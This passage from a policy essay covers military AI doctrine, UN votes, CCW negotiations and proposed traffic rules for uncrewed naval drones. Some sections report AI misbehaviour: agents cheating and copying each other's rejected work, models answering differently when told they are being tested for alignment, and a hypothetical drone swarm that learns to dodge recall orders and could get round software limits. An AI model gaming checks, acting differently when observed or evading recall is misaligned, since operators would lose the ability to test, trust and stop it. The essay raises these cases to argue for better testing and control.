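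Russia's UN papers allow an "upper-level control system" to intervene in a weapon's operation. If that system were an AI supervisor, it might well detect the cheating, as Vaid's reviewer did. But it would also have to stop the other agents from copying the work it rejected. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting a rejected cheat from the shared record would be enough. None of the texts in the table regulates what AI agents may see of one another's work.

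### Whether doctrine is the wrong place to look

A defence official could fairly object that doctrine only teaches principles, and that militaries control machines through test plans, contracts, manuals and classified guidance. All three militaries keep relevant texts secret. Good engineering can also prevent a failure that nobody has named. Testers who had never heard of misalignment would still find that the patrol swarm missed recalls near islands if they ran it through a thousand missions and sent recall orders at random moments.

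This objection is correct that silence proves little, so the table cannot be read as a ranking of how safe each country's weapons are.

The objection is weaker where it assumes that ordinary tests would find the problem. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100, varying factors such as the chance of success and the number of civilian casualties. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3. All 20 models became less willing, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's average fell from about 27 to almost zero.

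The sentence also changed what the answers depended on. The chance of success mattered most for 17 of the models without it, while civilian casualties mattered most for 12 when it was included. Chupilkin does not conclude that the models were deceiving anyone, and military testers would rarely tell a system so plainly that it was being tested. But testers who have not considered that a system might behave better when observed would have no reason to run the same trial with and without signs of a test.

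The other experiments support the same answer. Testers who examined Vaid's agents one at a time would have recorded a cheating rate of 7 percent, and testers who never gave GPT-5.2 a deadline would have called it cautious. The dangerous behaviour appeared only under conditions that someone had to think to include. Random recall orders would expose the swarm, but a tester would have to suspect that the timing of recalls mattered. Testers can therefore use an explanation of how a system can go wrong to decide which conditions to vary.

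Classified guidance could contain such explanations, but they would help only if they reached the people who train and operate the systems, such as the engineer who chooses the swarm's score. Many of these people work for private companies or serve in ordinary crews, and may not have access to the guidance.

Outsiders can check whether a military understands the danger by reading its public requests for proposals. These might require suppliers to test agents in teams, or to show that a system behaves the same when it cannot detect that it is being tested. Either requirement would be good evidence that the military understands the danger, even if its doctrine never mentions it.

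## What the differences have meant for arms control

By early December 2026 the United States, China and Russia had not agreed on any new legally binding limit on military AI. Their behaviour in negotiations follows only loosely from what their doctrines acknowledge. The United States publishes the most detailed rules for its own weapons, but after backing the main international texts on military AI until 2024, it began voting against them. Russia has opposed most of these texts. China tends to support general principles and to abstain or stay out when a text becomes more specific.

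### An American declaration and three summits

The State Department wrote the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy to spread American practice to other armed forces. It announced the text in February 2023 and issued the final version on 9 November. The Congressional Research Service counts 58 endorsing states as of 27 November 2024, with China and Russia not among them.

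The declaration is not legally binding. States that endorse it commit to being able to deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour, a commitment taken almost directly from the Pentagon's 2020 AI principles. They also commit to training personnel to guard against automation bias, which the declaration addresses more explicitly than the American weapons directive does. The February version included a promise of human control over nuclear decisions, but the State Department dropped it in November.

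Endorsing all this required very little of the United States, because it had already adopted most of it. China had little to gain from endorsing a rival's rules, even if it could have nominally complied with them.

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM. About 60 states, including the United States and China, joined a general call to action at The Hague in February 2023. The hosts did not invite Russia. The United States endorsed a more detailed text in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries at the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, signed the declaration, and that neither the United States nor China did.

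The texts grew more specific over those three years, which may explain why China left after the first. That explains the American withdrawal less well, because the A Coruña declaration covered testing, training and human responsibility, and the Pentagon already has rules on all three. The change of administration in the White House is a more obvious explanation.

### Votes in the General Assembly

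The UN General Assembly's votes on lethal autonomous weapons show the same American reversal.

| Vote on LAWS | For–against–abstaining | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152–4–11 | For | Abstained | Against |
| December 2024 | 166–3–15 | For | Abstained | Against |
| December 2025 | 164–6–7 | Against | Abstained | Against |

The Pentagon's weapons directive was the same 2023 text at all three votes. The United States acknowledged the same dangers when it voted yes as when it voted no, so doctrine cannot explain the change.

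The resolution that Washington rejected in 2025 did not restrict any weapons. According to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, it encouraged states to hold further exchanges and asked the parties to the CCW, the UN weapons convention, to finish their draft "with a view to future negotiation". It also expressed concern about miscalculation, escalating conflicts and weapons reaching "unauthorized recipients". Support has held up without the United States, with 163 states backing the next version in autumn 2026, according to the campaign's *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

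A second resolution covers military AI in general, including software that does not fire weapons. The United States voted for it in 2024 and against it in 2025. Klare quotes the American delegation's fear of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". That is a strong objection, given that the text's main new element was three days of informal discussion in Geneva. The General Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Russia also voted against it. China neither opposed it nor abstained, so it either voted in favor or did not vote.

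*AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) describes the resulting UN discussions as an additional forum for norms on military AI. They may be more useful than the talks on lethal autonomous weapons systems for addressing the erosion of human control, since that danger arises mostly in software at headquarters. But delegations have little shared vocabulary, because Russia rejects the terms "explainability" and "reliability" for such talks.

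### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The CCW's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons has come closest to an agreement among all three states. In May 2023 its members, including the United States, China and Russia, adopted a report by consensus. It said that states should, when necessary, limit a weapon's types of target and the duration, area and scale of its use. The report was not a treaty, and "when necessary" left each state to decide when to apply the limits. Still, the limits are sensible, and they would help if operators lost control of a swarm, although the diplomats who agreed to them were thinking mainly about the law of war.

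Later that year the convention's parties told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The Dutch chair then repeatedly revised a draft known as the rolling text. In September 2025, 42 states called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries agreed on a text defining LAWS on 5 September 2026.

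The convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and was supposed to decide what to do with this work. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak, and delegates spent the week meeting informally. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold 2026) reconstructs how the main proposal changed.

| Stage | What the draft would have had states do |
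|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | Either "negotiate" or "consider and formulate" either a protocol or some other instrument |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument by consensus, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

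Løvold works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, but news agencies broadly confirm the account. Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that states agreed to develop a possible accord by 2028 without committing to binding rules. Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post.

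Russia seems to have been responsible for the last cuts. It reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. This fits Russia's position that existing law already covers these weapons. The United States had joined Russia in weakening the draft earlier.

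Løvold's account does not mention China. The convention works by consensus, so a single objector can block a treaty, and Russia's refusal may have spared China from saying whether it would accept one broader than its own proposed ban, which covers only weapons that combine five features. It will remain unclear how firmly China supports a treaty as long as Russia objects first.

The majority could negotiate outside the CCW. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) quotes Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, who thinks this depends on whether the next two years of talks produce anything. The precedent is the Oslo Process, in which willing governments moved their talks out of the CCW and agreed a ban on cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, China and Russia never joined that ban.

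An Oslo-style treaty on autonomous weapons could still discourage sales and make some weapons disreputable. It would do much less to prevent unintended escalation, a danger that arises when two navies' autonomous machines meet, because the navies with the most of these machines would be outside the treaty.

### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

In November 2023 Biden and Xi agreed to open government talks on AI, and delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 with AI risk on the agenda. The White House said the delegations discussed AI safety and risk management, and that American officials also complained of China's misuse of the technology. China, in its account, complained of American restrictions on its AI industry. Neither government's public summary mentioned weapons that escape their operators' control.

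The foreign ministry led the Chinese delegation, which included officials from civilian ministries and the Party's foreign affairs office. Probably none of them could have committed the PLA to anything, so the meeting was a poor place to discuss drones, even if somebody raised the subject.

The Lima statement on human control of nuclear decisions came six months later. It is the clearest result of these contacts, but it set no rules for other military AI.

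Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. China's summary of the meeting listed AI as a subject for cooperation alongside telecom fraud and infectious disease, which suggests that Beijing was thinking of civilian uses. Days later Hegseth said that he and China's defence minister, Dong Jun, had agreed to set up military channels to "deconflict and deescalate" problems. If someone answers it, such a channel could be more useful than a general statement about AI in the first hour after a clash between drones.

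### Does shared fear make agreement likelier?

The case for optimism is that neither side gains from an accident. If the patrol swarm and the foreign frigate open fire on each other because of how their software interacts, both governments face a crisis they did not choose. A rule that prevents this leaves both better off, so each has some reason to obey it even if it distrusts the other.

A little algebra helps to show when this works. Suppose a rule would reduce the yearly chance of an accidental clash from *p* to *q*. A clash would cost a state *L*, and obeying the rule costs it *C* in lost military advantage. The state gains from the rule if

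(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *C*

Suppose a navy estimates the chance of a clash at 2 percent a year, expects a clash to cost $100 billion, and believes a rule would halve the chance. The rule is then worth $1 billion a year to the navy. Keeping drones a couple of miles away from foreign warships in peacetime would probably cost much less than that. Giving up drones that can choose targets without a radio link might cost far more, if the enemy's jammers would then make the whole fleet useless.

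Fear of losing control affects only the left side of the inequality. A government that had never thought about machines escalating a crisis would put *p* near zero and see no point in any rule. Acknowledging the risk is therefore almost necessary for an agreement to prevent accidents, but it isn't enough, because *C* can still be larger than the left side.

This explanation fits the record fairly well. All three governments reserve nuclear launch for a person, which requires them to give up almost nothing, but none has accepted a treaty on autonomous weapons, under which they could lose a great deal. It also suggests why the United States could change its votes without changing its doctrine. An administration that wants dominance in AI will see more to lose from any restriction, however much it worries about accidents.

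The argument is weak where the countries' fears only seem similar. A rule meant to prevent accidents would not ease China's worry about American weapons that work well, or Russia's worry about foreign standards. And a government that likes to apply pressure in a crisis may not want *p* to fall as far as it could.

Fear of falling behind is harder to address. At A Coruña the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each side does better by arming, whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither armed. States near Russia act as though they face one. Poland abstained on the 2025 LAWS resolution, and several countries were reportedly planning to leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines.

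But the dilemma applies much more to rules that require giving up a useful weapon than to rules that make the weapon easier to stop. If one navy fits its drones with a reliable cut-off and its rival does not, the first navy loses little and has fewer runaway boats. Governments miss an opportunity when they treat both kinds of rule as the same sacrifice.

Each side also suspects the other of using talks to slow it down. CNAS recommended in 2023 that the United States negotiate confidence-building measures on military AI with China. The same list of recommendations begins with "bold action to constrain China's progress in AI for military and repressive purposes". A Chinese official could reasonably see these as parts of a single policy, though an American reader can see them as separate. Americans have similar suspicions about China's proposed ban.

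One reply is to choose rules that bind both sides from the first day and leave research alone. A limit on how close two boats may come, for example, cannot be used to slow a rival's laboratories. But a government can still use the talks themselves as leverage. China suspended its regular maritime safety meetings with the American military in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and resumed them only in 2024. A government that feared an accident above everything else would have kept those meetings going during the tension, when they were most useful.

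### Why nobody can count software

Even a government that wants an agreement needs a way to detect cheating by the other side. Nuclear treaty inspectors could count missile silos in satellite images. Limits on military AI are harder to verify because two drones that look identical can run different software, and a technician can replace that software minutes after an inspector leaves.

Letting inspectors read the program would not solve this. Even with full access, they would struggle to tell what the swarm's image-recognition model will do, since its own engineers can miss what it has learned. Few navies would allow such access anyway, because an opponent who studied the model could work out which patterns of paint would fool it. Human control is harder still to verify, because a log of approvals does not show whether the officer understood what they were approving.

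Governments can avoid part of the problem by regulating what machines visibly do. For example, a frigate's radar records how close a drone came, so neither navy needs the other's code to settle a dispute about the distance.

Cryptography could help settle disputes after an incident. A navy could record each patrol and run the recording through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing even one second of the recording would produce a different string. The navy would send the string to the other navy every day and keep the recording secret. After a collision, it could release the relevant recording, and the other navy could recompute the string to confirm that nobody had altered the file since the string was sent. This would not prove that the recording was genuine to begin with, but a navy that doctored its logs would have to do so every day,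 before it knew which recording would matter.

### What American and Chinese specialists recommend

Besides confidence-building measures, CNAS's 2023 list recommends crisis-management arrangements that do not depend on AI, and making military AI "a fundamental pillar of diplomacy with China related to nuclear weapons". The last recommendation is ambitious, because such diplomacy hardly exists. A 2021 CNAS paper by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre is more practical. It suggests an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on Cold War rules for warships.

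Andrew Imbrie and Elsa Kania argued in a 2019 CSET paper for pragmatic engagement with rivals on AI safety and stability. CSET's later surveys of Chinese journals make that idea more plausible. The surveys also suggest that talks should include engineers and researchers like those who wrote the articles, since diplomats have done most of the talking so far.

Chinese specialists put more emphasis on forbidden targets. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired American general, wrote in 2020 about an unofficial dialogue in which participants from Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution discussed which targets should be off limits to AI-enabled weapons.

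Rules about targets and rules about conduct deal with different problems. A ban on attacking nuclear command posts limits what leaders may order, so it would help address China's fear of American weapons that work as intended. It would not stop a clash that nobody ordered. The American proposals on incidents would stop such a clash, but they do not change the imbalance that worries Beijing. An agreement that included both would give each side a benefit it would fear losing, although it would be much harder to negotiate than either part alone.

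### Traffic rules for uncrewed vessels

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement on 25 May 1972, after years in which their ships had shadowed, blocked and occasionally hit one another. The agreement required ships watching the other navy to keep far enough away to avoid a collision and forbade them to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at passing ships. Each side also had to give three to five days' notice of actions that could endanger navigation. The agreement did not limit weapons. Naval officers met every year to review complaints. Dangerous encounters became less frequent, though better political relations were probably part of the reason.

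The agreement does not cover the drone swarm in the strait, because it defines a warship partly by its crew and, among aircraft, covers only manned ones. The gap has already caused trouble elsewhere. In December 2016, a Chinese navy boat picked up an American underwater drone near the Philippines while the ship operating it was nearby. China returned it five days later.

A modest agreement could extend the 1972 rules to uncrewed surface vessels and aircraft on and above the high seas in peacetime, and parts of such an agreement already have support.

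| Proposed rule | Existing support |
|---|---|
| The craft signals that it is uncrewed and gives a radio channel to the officer responsible | None in the three states' AI texts, though the 1972 agreement requires ships to signal their intentions |
| It stays a fixed distance from foreign warships unless they agree to a closer approach | The American directive and Russia's UN papers both limit the area of a weapon's use |
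| If someone fires on it, it withdraws, and it may return fire only on an officer's order | China's 2022 paper, which says AI should help prevent unintended conflicts from escalating |
| If it loses contact it moves away from other ships, and a separate timer stops it after a set period | The American duty to break off or ask an operator, Russia's limits on duration, and China's 2021 call for suspension at any time |
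| Its navy announces large swarm exercises three to five days ahead | The notice rule in the 1972 agreement |

A rule for drones would have to give the safe distance as a number. In 1972 the Soviets wanted fixed distances and the Americans refused, so the agreement relies on captains to judge what is safe. Software cannot follow an instruction to stay "well clear" until an engineer decides how many metres that means. If the navies don't agree on a figure, each side's engineers will choose their own, and a drone could comply with one navy's limit while violating the other's.

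In the frigate incident, the drones would have stopped at the agreed distance, and the frigate's crew would have known that nobody was aboard them and whom to call. If the frigate's automated defences had fired anyway, the surviving drones would have turned away. The rule on returning fire matters most because it stops one machine's fire from automatically triggering another's. A captain under attack may have to shoot at once to protect a crew, but an officer ashore controlling an empty boat can take twenty minutes to decide instead of ninety seconds. At worst, waiting would lead to the loss of some hardware.

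The rules would help less with other dangers. A drone that mistook a fishing boat for a missile boat could sink it while following every rule. A swarm that had learned to avoid recalls might also learn to get around a distance limit in its software, which is why the timer has to be separate. The other navy could not inspect that timer, but over many patrols it could see whether drones stopped after losing contact.

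Such rules also have limited power to prevent deliberate risk-taking. The United States and China both accepted a voluntary code for unplanned encounters at sea in 2014, but in June 2023 a Chinese destroyer cut across the bow of an American one in the Taiwan Strait at about 150 yards. The code failed there because the close approach was deliberate. Accidents between machines should be easier to prevent, since no captain is choosing to take the risk.

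### Where each government would object

The Pentagon would probably dislike the rule on returning fire. Its 2023 directive exempts from senior review some supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vessels, and its new Autonomous Warfare Command is supposed to use cheap drones in large numbers. Officers could cite the 2016 capture of a drone to argue that forbidding a boat to defend itself invites its seizure. They would also worry that China could surround a drone with fishing boats and coast guard ships, which a rule about warships would not cover. Extending the distance rule to all government vessels would help, but it would still not cover boats that Beijing calls private.

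China would have a more basic objection, which is that it does not want American forces near its coast at all. Chinese officials have compared safety rules for such encounters to giving a speeding driver a seat belt. On this view, an agreement makes American patrols safer and therefore more frequent. Beijing still accepted the 2014 code, and it now has large uncrewed forces that will meet other navies further from home. It would find the rules easier to accept if they stated that they do not affect anyone's legal claims at sea.

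Russia would first want the rules not to apply in wartime. Ukrainian uncrewed boats have sunk several of its warships in the Black Sea, and no Russian captain will let one approach just because it broadcasts the right signal. In peacetime, Moscow's usual complaint about foreign AI standards would have less force if the text never mentioned AI. The rules concern where a vessel goes and when it shoots, so they would work just as well for a boat steered by a simple program. Washington and Moscow have also extended the 1972 agreement before without renegotiating it, by adding a protocol in 1973 to protect non-military ships.
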